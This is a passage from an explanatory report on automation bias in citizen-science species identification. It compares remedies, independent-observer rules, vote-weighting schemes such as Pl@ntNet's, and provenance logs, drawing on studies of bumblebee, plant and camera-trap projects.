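eBird advises observers who are unsure to report either a pair of species, such as short-billed/long-billed dowitcher, or a broader group, such as "shorebird sp." The photo check ignores these entries, so a cautious observer gets no feedback from it. On iNaturalist, a genus-level record may also fail to reach research grade. Projects that want honest answers need to make broader records easy to enter and easy for researchers to find.

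### Warnings and training

A birder can't tell from the warning "AI can make mistakes" which suggestion to doubt. The lesson in the first mushroom experiment was similarly general and had no significant effect. Model cards describe a model's training data, intended uses and known weaknesses. Ziadeh and Knoche report that some studies found these cards reduced automation bias, while others found no effect.

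More specific warnings look more promising. LabelAId's advice about driveways appeared just after someone placed a doubtful label, and it addressed the project's most common mistake. The experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effects of its timing or of feeling observed. Still, a bird app could easily add a similar note whenever it suggests a worm-eating warbler, explaining that chipping sparrows have a similar trill and how to tell the two apart. If such notes appear too often, people may ignore them or reject good suggestions.

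Training that deliberately includes machine errors would give volunteers practice at rejecting wrong names. They might identify 20 recordings using an app's suggestions, some of which are wrong, and then be told which ones and what they should have noticed. The feedback matters because volunteers rarely find out about their mistakes in the field. Using the app's real errors should also help them learn which species it confuses.

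Seeing errors is not enough by itself. A few early errors made no meaningful difference in the greenhouse-gas experiment, while a long run of errors in the insect experiment left trained participants with lasting distrust. If the app is wrong in half the training examples but right nine times out of ten in actual use, volunteers may learn to reject too many of its answers. The trainer should therefore tell them the app's real error rate.

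Some evidence on training people to notice their own errors comes from medicine, in studies that did not involve AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common thinking errors made fewer diagnostic mistakes in written cases. In another study, training medical students to use cognitive forcing did not reduce their errors. People may also skip optional lessons. Six of the 17 people who used LabelAId never opened its pages of examples.

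### How the remedies compare

The third column gives the most relevant result for each remedy, and the fourth says whether that result came from volunteers.

| Remedy | Error it targets | Best evidence | Volunteers? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Commission errors | Buçinca and colleagues: three kinds of forcing together cut overreliance from 64% to 48%; Fogliato and colleagues: small gain when the AI was wrong, small loss when it was right | No: online workers and veterinary radiologists | Extra work, dislike, clinging to a wrong first answer |
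| Warning after a doubtful answer (LabelAId) | The volunteer's own wrong labels | Li and colleagues: precision of 89%, against 64% without it | No: paid newcomers using a volunteer project | False alarms, distraction, possibly time |
| eBird's photo check | Wrong species names on photographs | eBird describes the design but gives no results | In use by volunteers, but without results | Missed mistakes; observers may take silence as approval |
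| Explanations | Commission errors | Leichtmann and colleagues: more correct mushroom decisions | No: members of the public | Can make wrong names more convincing |
| Confidence display | Accepting doubtful names | Buçinca and colleagues: no clear gain over an explanation alone | No: online workers | People may ignore or misread the numbers |
| Hiding doubtful guesses | Following weak suggestions | Bondi and colleagues: higher accuracy on difficult photographs | Photographs from a volunteer project, but not a test of its volunteers | Loses the guesses that are right |
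| Examples of several species | Accepting the first name | *PCNN*: accuracy rose from 55% to 65% | No: people in an experiment | More to compare; people reject more right names |
| Genus-level answers | Names too precise for the evidence | Western Australian plant records: 83% of mistakes were in the right genus | Volunteers' records, but no experiment | Less detail, and some records reach fewer scientists |
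| Accuracy warnings | Trusting the AI where it is weak | Ziadeh and Knoche: studies of model cards disagree | No: mostly other kinds of data analysis | People may ignore them or distrust good suggestions |
| Training with machine errors | Commission errors | Beck and colleagues: three early errors, without a lesson, had no meaningful effect | No: online workers | Preparation time and possibly lasting distrust |

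## Independent observers and rules for whose identification prevails

A second observer can catch a mistake that the first accepted from an app, but not if both accept the same suggestion. Suppose two people each misidentify 20% of photographs. They will both be wrong about the same photograph 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if both copy an app with that error rate. On a platform that requires two matching names, the copiers would confirm at least five times as many mistakes as the independent observers. The difference is probably larger, because independent observers who are both wrong may choose different names, which would keep the record from being confirmed.

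### What a copied vote is worth

Most pairs of observers fall between these extremes. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one person's mistake makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they are always wrong together. If each is wrong 20% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which is 12% when ρ is 0.5.

For a larger group, the same idea gives an effective number of votes:

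effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the effective number of votes from the variance of the average vote. If one vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance. Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent votes.

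Recruiting more people helps little when their votes are correlated. However large the group, its effective number of independent votes can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent voters.

The formula doesn't show how often the majority will be right, because that also depends on why the errors are correlated. If five people work independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Suppose instead that they all copy one suggestion on half the photographs, and that the suggestion is also right 80% of the time. The correlation is then 0.5, and the majority is right 87% of the time. If the errors are correlated because some photographs are harder than others for everybody, a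 standard model with the same correlation gives about 82%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews earlier work that makes the same point about juries and elections.

They also describe how a group can go wrong when people answer in turn. Once the first few answers agree, it can be rational for the next person to ignore their own impression and follow the others, and everyone after that has even more reason to do so. Identifiers on iNaturalist answer in turn and can see earlier identifications. However, this research comes from economics and political science and didn't study people identifying insects.

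### Volunteers who see one another's answers

BeeWatch, a British project in which volunteers identify photographs of bumblebees, has tested this influence directly. Up to ten people identify each photograph independently, and software calculates whether they agree closely enough to accept a species. If they don't, the photograph goes to an expert. In *Consensus Building in On-Line Citizen Science* (2022), Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues added a step before expert review, asking 61 volunteers to reconsider their own identifications of 72 photographs on which the group had failed to agree.

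Depending on the photograph, volunteers saw one of four kinds of information. A pie chart of everybody's votes raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. A list of each voter's experience and past accuracy raised it by 12.5 points, and computer-generated text comparing the features of the competing species raised it by 11.9. Comments from other volunteers raised accuracy the most, by 18.6 points.

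The voters' ratings produced a net improvement only when at least half of the original votes were already for the right species. When fewer were, comments and generated text still helped, probably because they made people look at the bee again. One volunteer, for example, pointed out that dark wings and a single yellow band suggested a southern cuckoo bee.

No group took a second look without new information, so looking again may explain part of the gains. The experiment also tested the influence of other people rather than a machine. Still, it suggests that a project would do well to collect independent answers first and then let people discuss the features they saw, without showing them the vote count.

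### Suggestions that volunteers could filter

The same research group later tested AI suggestions on BeeWatch's successor site. Sharma, Colucci-Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Image Recognition as a “Dialogic AI Partner” Within Biodiversity Citizen Science*, studied people using the site's training tool to practise identifying the 22 British bumblebee species. Their study is the closest researchers have come to measuring what project volunteers do with wrong suggestions.

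The researchers trained an image classifier on the project's own photographs. Its top prediction was correct for 51.9% of the test images, and the correct species was among its top three for 69.5%. This is weak compared with published bumblebee classifiers that exceed 90%, but those mostly worked with better pictures and easier species.

Volunteers in the comparison group used an interactive key. They ticked features they could see, such as the order of the stripes, and the key shaded out species that lacked them. The AI version added the model's three most likely species, with tips for telling them apart. When a volunteer ticked a feature, the software removed any suggestion that didn't match and replaced it with the next most likely species that did. Volunteers could still submit any of the 22 species. After each answer, they saw whether they were right and what they should have noticed.

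The tool had a set of 49 easy photographs, mostly of common species, and a set of 35 difficult ones that covered 21 species. The table shows how often volunteers chose the right species:

| Photographs | Key only | Key with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, right species in the AI's original top three | 65% | 69% |
| Easy, right species missing from it | 35% | 41% |
| Difficult, right species in the AI's original top three | 50% | 65% |
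| Difficult, right species missing from it | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy did not fall when all three original suggestions were wrong. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, online workers who were immediately shown a wrong suggestion did far worse than those with no AI. The filter may explain the difference, because volunteers who ticked a feature used direct evidence to change the AI's list, and the right species could then appear on it. Volunteers also didn't rush. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, they took about 31 seconds per photograph, the same as with the key alone.

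But the experiment didn't test suggestions that volunteers couldn't filter, so it can't show that the filter was responsible. The immediate feedback, which is rare in the field, could also have taught volunteers to distrust the model.

The study has more serious limits. It did not randomly assign volunteers to the key or the AI version. The site offered the key from 2014 and replaced it with the AI version in 2020, so the comparison is between different people in different years. The analysis allowed for differences between individual users and photographs, but it couldn't rule out a change over time in who came to the site. Only 48 of the 849 people who tried the easy photographs used the AI version, compared with 62 of the 105 who tried the difficult ones. The results for wrong suggestions come from just eight easy photographs and ten difficult ones.

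Volunteers could also switch the AI off, and did so for about 16% of the identifications they made after it was introduced. If the people who switched it off were the ones it confused, the remaining results would look too good.

The paper's overall accuracy for the key alone on difficult photographs is also hard to explain. It is given as 46.7%, which is lower than both of the figures that should make it up, 50% and 59%. The researchers may have averaged them in different ways, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on the last row of the table.

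Even if the figures are right, accuracy could be equal because some volunteers gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong suggestions while others used its suggestions to correct mistakes. The tool didn't collect an answer before showing the AI's list, so there is no way to tell from the figures whether this happened.

### Who should have the final say

Sharma and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the final identification after the volunteer and the AI had each given an answer. The simplest was to accept the volunteer's answer.

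The researchers sorted the 22 species into five groups of look-alikes. The second rule selected the AI's highest-ranked suggestion from the same group as the volunteer's answer. If none of the AI's top three suggestions was in that group, the volunteer's answer stood.

The third rule combined the two answers with Bayes' theorem, using tables of how often volunteers and the AI had each mistaken one species for another. The species with the highest resulting odds became the final identification.

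Adding the reported improvements to the starting figures gives an accuracy of about 68% on easy photographs and 59% on difficult ones when volunteers had the final say, and about 77% and 50% when the AI did. The AI was therefore more accurate than the volunteers on common bees but less accurate on rare ones, so a project that always gave the same one the final say would lose some accuracy. The Bayesian combination was the most accurate over the two sets together, at 66%.

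A combination of this kind can also help identify the records that need more work. When the researchers accepted only species with odds above 1, meaning that one species was more likely than all the others together, they kept 91.8% of the images and accuracy rose to 70.3%. These figures imply that only about 18% of the excluded answers were right. It makes sense for an expert to check those first, although nearly 30% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

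The volunteer had already seen the AI's suggestions, so this method counts some evidence twice. If the volunteer judged first, the human answer used in the formula would be less influenced by the AI.

### How Pl@ntNet weighs its users' votes

Asking for more votes isn't always practical. Pl@ntNet, a plant identification app with more than six million users, has many observations that only one person has ever named. That person has usually seen the AI's suggestions, which the app displays alongside similar photographs. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, explain how the project decides which names to trust. Its algorithm repeats the following steps until the results stop changing:

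1. Every user starts with a weight of about 0.74.
2. For each observation, the algorithm adds up the weights behind each name and provisionally accepts the heaviest.
3. It marks the observation as valid if that name has a total weight of at least 2 and at least 70% of all the weight cast.
4. It counts the species that each user has identified correctly, according to these provisional names. A species in the user's own valid observations counts as one, and a species named only in other people's pictures counts as a tenth.
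5. It gives each user a new weight based on that count, n:

weight = √n − n^0.2 + 0.74

A user with eight species has a weight of about 2.05, just enough to validate an observation alone. If one newcomer disagrees, that user still has 73% of the weight and the record stays valid. If two newcomers agree on another name, the user's share drops to 58% and the record becomes invalid. A botanist with 100 species has a weight of about 8.2 and could replace the eight-species user's identification with their own.

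iNaturalist, in contrast, gives every identifier one vote. Lefort and colleagues compared the two approaches on 26,811 observations from south-western Europe that at least one of 98 known experts had named. Pl@ntNet's method matched the experts 99% of the time, a simple majority 97%, and a two-thirds rule like iNaturalist's 60%.

The low figure for the two-thirds rule is misleading. The test counted observations with a single vote as failures for that rule, and only about 64% of the observations had more than one. On the rest, the only vote was the expert's, so any method that accepts single votes was bound to be right. The 1,263 observations on which people disagreed allow a fairer comparison. On these, Pl@ntNet's method recovered almost 90% of the species the experts had named, compared with 71% for a simple majority and 41% for the two-thirds rule. However, the experts' own votes still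 counted, which favours a method that gives experienced users more weight.

The weights measure how often users' identifications prove correct, but not how users arrived at them. A beginner could photograph eight common plants, accept eight correct AI suggestions and, once others had confirmed them, gain the power to validate records alone. If the beginner then accepted a wrong suggestion, the algorithm would accept it too, because it came from a trusted user. Lefort and colleagues didn't test how often this happens.

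### Letting the AI vote

They tested several ways of giving the AI a vote, the most obvious being to treat it as another user. But the AI identifies so many species that its weight soon overwhelmed everyone else's. The next version of the model would then have learned mostly from the previous version's answers, which they call a dangerous feedback loop.

They next gave the AI a fixed weight of 1.7. Because this is below 2, the AI couldn't validate an observation alone, but it could block two moderately experienced users who agreed on a different name. In a third version, the AI could only invalidate an observation, not change the name. In the fourth, it voted with its fixed weight only when its confidence passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 gave the best results of all the methods and kept the most data.

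Automation bias is a problem for these last results. Suppose a newcomer accepts a wrong suggestion from the AI. The newcomer's weight of 0.74 isn't enough to confirm the observation. If the AI then votes for the same name with a weight of 1.7, the total is 2.44 with no disagreement, and the record becomes valid. The AI's suggestion would in effect be counted twice, as can happen with Gravity Spy's formula. An AI that can only invalidate records avoids this, but it also can't correct a wrong name.

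Lefort and colleagues found that the AI was underconfident on the expert-checked plants as a whole but overconfident in its highest scores on plants that people disagreed about, where its vote would matter most. They therefore advise recalibrating the model before using the confidence rule, and their standard algorithm gives the AI no vote.

### Camera traps: agreement as a filter

Camera-trap projects can more easily have people and software identify animals independently, because the pictures are stored on a server. One such project, MammalWeb, collects wildlife pictures from across the United Kingdom. *Increasing citizen scientist accuracy with artificial intelligence on UK camera-trap data* (Sharpe, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of answers on the same 4,849 short sequences of images. Judged by the most common answer for each sequence, registered volunteers were right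 97% of the time. Anonymous visitors who used touch screens in a Newcastle museum were right 71% of the time, and an AI model 78%.

Sharpe and colleagues then accepted an answer only if people and the AI agreed:

| Who had to agree with the AI | Sequences with agreement | Accuracy when they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| First registered volunteer | 3,676 | 96% |
| Most common answer from registered volunteers | 3,321 | 97% |
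| Most common answer from museum visitors | 1,713 | 98% |

The last row shows how useful independence can be, because two rather unreliable sources produced very reliable answers when they matched. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of sequences (0.29 × 0.22). If they chose the same wrong animal in one-fifth of those cases, about 98% of their agreements would be right. If the museum's screens had shown the AI's answer, visitors might have agreed with it far more often, and their agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the answer was right.

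However, agreement settled only about a third of the sequences. Sharpe and colleagues suggest sending the others to registered volunteers. For those volunteers, adding the AI made little difference to accuracy but could save a lot of work, since one person's answer would often be enough instead of the nearly seven each sequence had received.

Snapshot Safari, which runs camera traps in African reserves, uses more elaborate rules. Volunteers see the pictures and a list of species on Zooniverse, and a tool called Caesar compares their choices with the model's prediction. Palmer, Huebner and colleagues (2021) report in *Crowdsourcing, computing, and conservation* that this cut the number of volunteers needed for each set of Serengeti pictures from 16.0 to 8.1, and the time needed to process a six-month batch of pictures from 452 days to 209.

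The rules depend on the species. If the model is 80% confident that it has found a wildebeest, which it usually recognises well, the project accepts the label once the first five volunteers agree. Most other species need around ten votes or more, and pictures that still have no majority after 15 votes go to the research team. *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* (Huebner, Palmer and Packer, 2024) checked the results against 5,314 expert labels. The AI alone was wrong 34.9% of the time and the combined system 8.7%. The sample included every available record of the rare species, so both rates are probably higher than in the full collection.

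The improvement was greatest for animals with few training examples. The model misidentified 83% of caracals, often as lions, and the volunteers reduced this to 3%. But adding volunteers made the results worse for two of the 44 kinds of animal. Errors rose from 7.2% to 9.5% for Thomson's gazelles and from 37.2% to 44.6% for aardwolves. Many volunteers identified aardwolves as striped hyenas, perhaps because they hoped to see a hyena.

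The aardwolf result shows that hiding the machine's answer from volunteers doesn't make their errors independent. The volunteers may share the same hopes, field guide or poor view of an animal at night. According to *Odds Law*, a larger group makes the majority more reliable only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If most people mistake aardwolves for hyenas, asking another twenty will make the wrong answer look more certain. Huebner and colleagues recommend that researchers check identifications of species known to be confused with others, even when the volunteers agree.

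### Two birders on one survey

The dependent double-observer method for surveying birds seems to contradict the case for independence. Two people stand together. One calls out each bird, and the other writes it down and quietly adds any that the first person missed. They may discuss a difficult identification, and they swap roles for the next survey.

In *Dependent double‐observer method reduces false‐positive errors in auditory avian survey data*, Strickfaden, Fagre and colleagues (2019) tested this indoors, with recordings of ten prairie species and no AI. Twelve volunteers, half of whom considered themselves experts, completed 175 simulated three-minute surveys, some alone and some in pairs. The researchers had assembled the recordings, so they knew which species sang and when.

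Experts misidentified 9.5% of the birds they reported when working alone and 3.2% when working in pairs. For beginners, the rate was 49.1% alone and 39.1% in pairs. Pairs recorded about as many birds per survey as people working alone, so they didn't reduce errors by reporting less. According to *A multispecies dependent double‐observer model*, even a small share of false detections can substantially bias estimates of wildlife populations.

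Both members of a pair heard the song, so each had direct evidence with which to question the other. Someone who clicks "agree" on a name without studying the photograph has no such basis for questioning it. The study compared pairs with one person alone, not with two people who wrote down their answers separately, so it shows that a second listener helps, but not that listening together is better than listening independently. Surveyors could do both by writing down their own answers before they talk.

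The beginners' results are a reason for projects not to rely only on the number of observers, since two people who don't know the songs can't correct each other very well. An app might help such a pair more than another beginner would, but Strickfaden and colleagues didn't test that.

### Four precedence rules

Even when a project collects identifications carefully, some of the observers' will conflict with the machine's. If the project sets a rule in advance for which one prevails, nobody has to choose between them after seeing which is more exciting.

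Suppose a volunteer watches a bumblebee with three yellow bands and a white tail. Garden and heath bumblebees both have these markings, but the garden bumblebee has a longer face. The volunteer sees a long face and records a garden bumblebee. The only photograph shows the bee from behind, and the app identifies it as a heath bumblebee with a score of 0.85.

If the observer prevails, the record stays as a garden bumblebee, which makes sense here because the volunteer saw the bee's face and the app didn't. If the app prevails above a threshold of 0.8, the record becomes a heath bumblebee, and the volunteer's view of the face, the most useful piece of evidence, has no effect. With a threshold of 0.9, the volunteer's answer would stand.

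If an expert decides, the record is not settled until the expert has reviewed it. The expert can't see the bee's face in the photograph either, but can ask the volunteer what it looked like and decide whether the description is good enough. Under the fourth rule, the record stays at a broader category, "bumblebee", which is certainly correct but doesn't help map where garden bumblebees live.

One bee can't show which rule is best overall. Imagine 100 such disagreements, in which the volunteer is right 55 times, the app 35 times and neither 10 times. In 40 of them the app's score is above the threshold, and it is right in 28 of those and the volunteer in 9. The expert can settle 80 of the 100 and gets 76 of them right. The numbers are invented:

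| Rule | Right species | Wrong species | No species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer prevails | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Machine always prevails | 35 | 65 | 0 |
| Machine prevails above the threshold, observer below it | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| Expert decides, or leaves it as "bumblebee" | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Record stays as "bumblebee" | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The threshold rule does well here only because high scores mark the cases where the app is more reliable. If the app were overconfident about disputed bees, as Pl@ntNet's model was about disputed plants, the rule could easily do worse than trusting the observer. The expert makes the fewest mistakes but has to examine all 100 records, and most projects lack expert time.

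A good objection to always favouring the observer is that it preserves human error. In the invented example, it leaves 45 wrong names. In the bumblebee study, letting the AI decide would have produced more correct answers on common species than letting the volunteers decide. The rule also treats a beginner who is confidently wrong the same as an expert who noticed something the camera didn't capture.

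Part of the answer is to separate what the observer saw from the name the observer gave it. The volunteer should have the last word on whether the bee's face looked long, because no one else was there. An expert or a well-tested model may be better able to judge whether a bee with a long face, three bands and a white tail is a garden bumblebee. The project can then correct the name without changing the observation. Sharma and colleagues also see value in keeping rejected identifications, since researchers may want to return to them when looking for a newly arrived species.

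The right rule also depends on which mistake is harder to undo. In Snapshot Safari, volunteers waste a few seconds if the model wrongly reports an animal in an empty picture, but if the project wrongly discards a picture as empty, it loses a record of the animal. Two volunteers therefore have to confirm when the model labels a picture empty, and if either disagrees, three more people look. Volunteers' own "empty" labels need the same safeguard. In the MammalWeb study, volunteers often chose "nothing" when an animal was there, perhaps because it was blurred or only partly in view.

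## Provenance logs: recording what was observed and what the machine supplied

A provenance log records whether the observer or the app supplied the name in each record. Without that information, a rule that favours the observer over the app is of little use. The log also lets other people see where an observer may have accepted a wrong suggestion, give that record less weight, and sometimes correct it, though it doesn't stop observers from accepting wrong suggestions.

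Nearly all the evidence on provenance logs comes from citizen science, but most of it is platforms' documentation and users' accounts. It shows what projects record and how people have used those records, but not how much a full log would improve a project's data.

### One record, field by field

Take the earlier example of the volunteer who sees a bumblebee's long face but photographs the bee only from behind. This time the volunteer gives in to the app. A full log of this invented record might look like this:

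| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original file | Unedited photograph, 12 June, 14:02 |
| Features noted | Three yellow bands, white tail, long face (14:04) |
| First identification | Garden bumblebee, fairly sure (14:05) |
| Machine suggestion | Heath bumblebee 0.85, garden bumblebee 0.11; model version 4.2 |
| Suggestion first shown | 14:06, after the first identification |
| Final identification | Heath bumblebee (14:07) |
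| Reason for change | "The app was confident" |
| Later reviews | 3 July: an expert who had not seen the suggestion changed it to garden bumblebee because of the long face |

Without the log, the database would contain a record of a heath bumblebee and a photograph that fits one, so the expert would have had no reason to change the identification. The volunteer still gave up a correct answer, but the log preserved the observation of the bee's long face, which was the best direct evidence and did not appear in the photograph.

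The project needs the original file in case someone later edits the picture with AI. It can also store a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. If anyone alters the file, its hash will no longer match the stored one. A hash can't reveal edits the observer made before uploading the picture.

The notes and the first identification need timestamps, because a description written after the suggestion appeared may describe the suggested species rather than the bee. The software should also record each change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one.

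A log should include the list of machine suggestions that the observer saw, as well as the top name and a version number. Saving the list is easier than reconstructing it later. In *Log computer vision taxon guesses*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one user points out that suggestions also depend on the exact image, on the place and date if the user asks for nearby species, and on the names other people have already given. According to Callaghan and colleagues, iNaturalist's curators update its classification of species daily, and the site doesn't publish old versions. A saved name may therefore no longer mean what it did when the observer chose it if curators later split the species in two.

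The time the suggestion appeared is the most useful field for detecting automation bias. If the volunteer had entered "heath bumblebee" before seeing the suggestion, the app could not have influenced that answer. If the volunteer had entered "don't know" and then picked the app's name, the identification would have come from the app. A switch from one species to another, as in this record, could be overreliance or a sensible correction, and the reason and later reviews help show which. If the app had displayed its suggestion first, nobody could tell what the volunteer would have said without it.

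If a project logged volunteers' first answers, experts could check a sample of records and count how often volunteers gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. Researchers currently need an experiment to measure that. Volunteers' own explanations are weaker evidence because people may not know why they changed their minds.

The log needs to record each review in the same detail as the original identification. If it doesn't show whether a reviewer saw the machine's suggestion, two people who copied that suggestion will look like independent observers.

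### iNaturalist's computer-vision badge

iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* acknowledges that the small icon marking a suggested name doesn't show whether the user was following the suggestion or using it as "autofill".

Many people do use it as autofill, and some contributors to another forum discussion, *Thoughts on identifications using primarily Computer Vision Model*, also turn to the list when they have a mental blank. In *Include computer vision model version in identification metadata*, a user estimates that 85–90% of their observations of species they already know carry the badge, and says that some world experts have it on nearly every identification they make.

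If this estimate is typical, the badge is only weak evidence of automation bias. Everyone who blindly taps a suggestion gets the badge, but so do about 85% of people who already knew the species. By Bayes' rule, the badge multiplies the odds of blind acceptance by only 1/0.85, or about 1.2. The badge also misses some cases of overreliance, such as when an observer reads the suggestion and then types the same name, or gets the name from a different app.

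Experienced identifiers therefore look for other clues. One contributor who specialises in morels has seen pine cones, acorns and pieces of wood identified as morels, and infers that the users were following the software. The same contributor also suspects accounts that jump quickly between unrelated and difficult groups. These are reasonable guesses, but they work best on absurd mistakes, because a user who accepts the software's suggestion of the wrong morel species looks much like one who tried honestly to identify it with a field guide and got it wrong.

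### What other platforms and data standards record

iRecord's log of suggestions comes closest to a working provenance log. But the description by Skinner and Hutchinson mentions no answer that recorders give before they see the suggestions. The log can therefore show that someone chose the top suggestion but not whether they would have chosen that name anyway.

iRecord plans to show verifiers whether the classifier agreed with the recorder. Verifiers could easily treat this agreement as extra support for the name, even though the recorder may have got the name from the classifier. It would be safer to show the comparison after the verifier has made a first judgement, and to log that the verifier saw it.

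Camera-trap projects often share data in a format called Camtrap DP. TDWG's *Data*, from the organisation that maintains biodiversity data standards, describes four fields that record where a label came from:

| Camtrap DP field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| classificationMethod | "human" or "machine" |
| classifiedBy | The person or software, such as "MegaDetector V5" |
| classificationTimestamp | The date and time of the classification |
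| classificationProbability | How certain the classification is, from 0 to 1 |

All four fields are optional, and each describes only the most recent classification. Suppose software labels a picture "badger" and a volunteer confirms it. The method field may then read "human", with the volunteer's name and the new date, as if the volunteer had identified the animal without help. The format allows several classifications of one picture, so a project could keep the software's label in a separate row. But it has no dedicated field for whether the volunteer saw that label before answering.

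Darwin Core, the vocabulary that most biodiversity databases use to exchange records, has fields for who identified an organism and when. Two other fields don't show whether a machine was involved in the identification, although they seem to. One records the type of evidence, and "machine observation" is one of the options. GBIF's camera-trap guide uses this term for data that devices collect, so a camera-trap picture is a machine observation even if a person names the animal. The other, identificationVerificationStatus, describes how far somebody has checked the name. *Verification status terms*, from the British biodiversity database NBN Atlas, allows "Accepted – considered correct" even when the verifier has seen no photograph or specimen but thinks the record is likely to be right. That status would be the same whether the observer or an app first proposed the name.

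More information disappears when iNaturalist sends records to GBIF. *From Observations to Interactions*, a 2026 abstract from iNaturalist, reports that the export format credits only one person with the identification, although at least two people are always involved. If the bumblebee record had been exported this way, a researcher might receive only the final name, one identifier and a date. GBIF may also change the name, because it matches every record to its own classification, sometimes only at the level of a broader group.

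The full history is still on iNaturalist, where Bürger and Chory got theirs for the paintbrush study. Darwin Core also has an optional extension with one row for each identification. iNaturalist has tested a newer format that can carry more detail, the Darwin Core Data Package, in a demonstration covering plants and their pollinators. It has not yet decided how it would use the format for its regular exports.

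Pl@ntNet puts human and machine identifications in separate GBIF datasets, which its *OpenData* lists as one with human validation and one without. In slides from November 2024, Pl@ntNet (2024) reports 13,856,500 records in GBIF, 87% identified by AI and 13% by people. The AI-identified records needed a score above 0.9 and had to pass filters for cultivated plants and for species outside their known region.

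This arrangement is simple and lets researchers leave out about 12 million machine-identified records at once. But it works only if people who combine the datasets keep track of where each record came from. When the automatic records first appeared, a user on iNaturalist's forum worried that they might not be easy to filter out of GBIF searches. The AI also influences the human-validated dataset, because Pl@ntNet's users have usually seen its suggestions before they choose a name.

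### Finding the records that a faulty model affected

A log is most obviously useful when a model turns out to have a systematic fault. In 2024 an iNaturalist user complained in *Include computer vision model version in identification metadata* that virtually all new records of *Ramaria formosa*, a coral fungus, came from Seek, a simpler app from the same organisation, and that all of them were wrong. iNaturalist had removed the species from its main model by June 2023, but Seek's older model was still suggesting it. Another user found the affected records with a single search, because iNaturalist stores which app submitted each observation.

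The search can't prove that Seek supplied each name, since Seek users can change the name before uploading, but it does produce a list that somebody can check. The user who complained reports more than 30,000 wrong species names to correct in this family of fungi, at about 15 seconds each. That comes to about 125 hours, not counting time spent explaining the corrections to observers.

A user asked iNaturalist to store the model version with every suggested identification. Several others saw no point in this, arguing that an identifier should judge the photograph and that a wrong name is wrong whichever model suggested it. They also noted that the version can usually be worked out from the identification's date.

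The critics are right about individual records. But the date is a poor guide to the version when some people are using an old app, and anyone looking for several thousand suspect records can't start by judging every photograph. One critic accepted that the version could be useful for analysing thousands of observations, and suggested including it in bulk downloads rather than displaying it beside each name.

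### Keeping the machine's answers out of its training data

A log can also help prevent a model from learning from names it suggested. Every year, iRecord's developers send accepted photographs to Naturalis, a Dutch natural history institute whose team builds the classifier. Some of these photographs may have wrong names that the classifier suggested.

Excluding every photograph whose accepted name matches the suggestion would do more harm than good, although it is the simplest solution. In a test on 6.2 million images, Skinner and Hutchinson found that the classifier's first suggestion was right 83% of the time, so this would remove most of the correct examples and leave a training set full of unusual photographs and disputed names. Excluding every iNaturalist identification with a badge would also discard a lot of work by experts who select the suggestion to save typing.

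A better rule would keep a photograph if at least one competent person had identified it without seeing the model's suggestion. Developers could send the remaining photographs to someone for an independent identification, starting with species that the model often confuses. They can apply this rule only if the log shows what each person saw before identifying the photograph.

Tests of the classifier have a similar problem. The 83% figure comes from comparing its suggestions with accepted names, some of which recorders may have taken from the classifier. Now that iRecord logs suggestions, its developers could calculate accuracy separately for records made without them.

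### Estimating where species live

Researchers who map species need to know how often each source of identifications is wrong. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, compared Zooniverse volunteers with two AI classifiers on 51,588 expert-labelled camera-trap images from Doñana National Park in Spain. The volunteers saw no AI suggestions, so the study does not measure automation bias.

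The volunteers had higher precision than either classifier for every kind of image, by day and at night. The classifiers had higher recall at night for four of the five types of animal. Santoro and colleagues then used each set of labels to estimate occupancy, the probability that a species used a given site. These are the typical estimates across the park for three of the animals:

| | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet (AI) | DeepFaune (AI) |
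|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | nearly 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |
| Badgers | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |

All the methods worked for deer, which were almost everywhere. For rabbits and hares, the estimate from DeepFaune's labels was more than three times as high as the one from the experts' labels. That could mislead the park's managers, because rabbits are the main prey of the endangered Iberian lynx.

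Santoro and colleagues also simulated surveys with known occupancy, varying precision and recall between 50% and 100%. Low precision caused by far the most error, while recall had only a small effect.

Suppose cameras at 100 sites take 500 pictures each, and rabbits live at 20 of the sites and appear in ten pictures at each. The software misses half of the rabbit pictures and mistakes one in every 1,000 other pictures for a rabbit. It will miss all ten pictures at an occupied site only about once in 1,000 times (0.5¹⁰), so it will nearly always find rabbits at all 20 sites. But at a site without rabbits, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. About 31 of the 80 empty sites would therefore appear to have rabbits, raising the total from 20 to more than 50.

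Standard occupancy models allow for missed animals but not for false reports. Some newer models allow for both, but they often need more information to distinguish false reports from real ones reliably. A provenance log could provide some of this information by separating identifications that people made unaided, those that software made alone, and those that people made after seeing a software suggestion. Experts could then check a sample from each group, and the model could use a different error rate for each.

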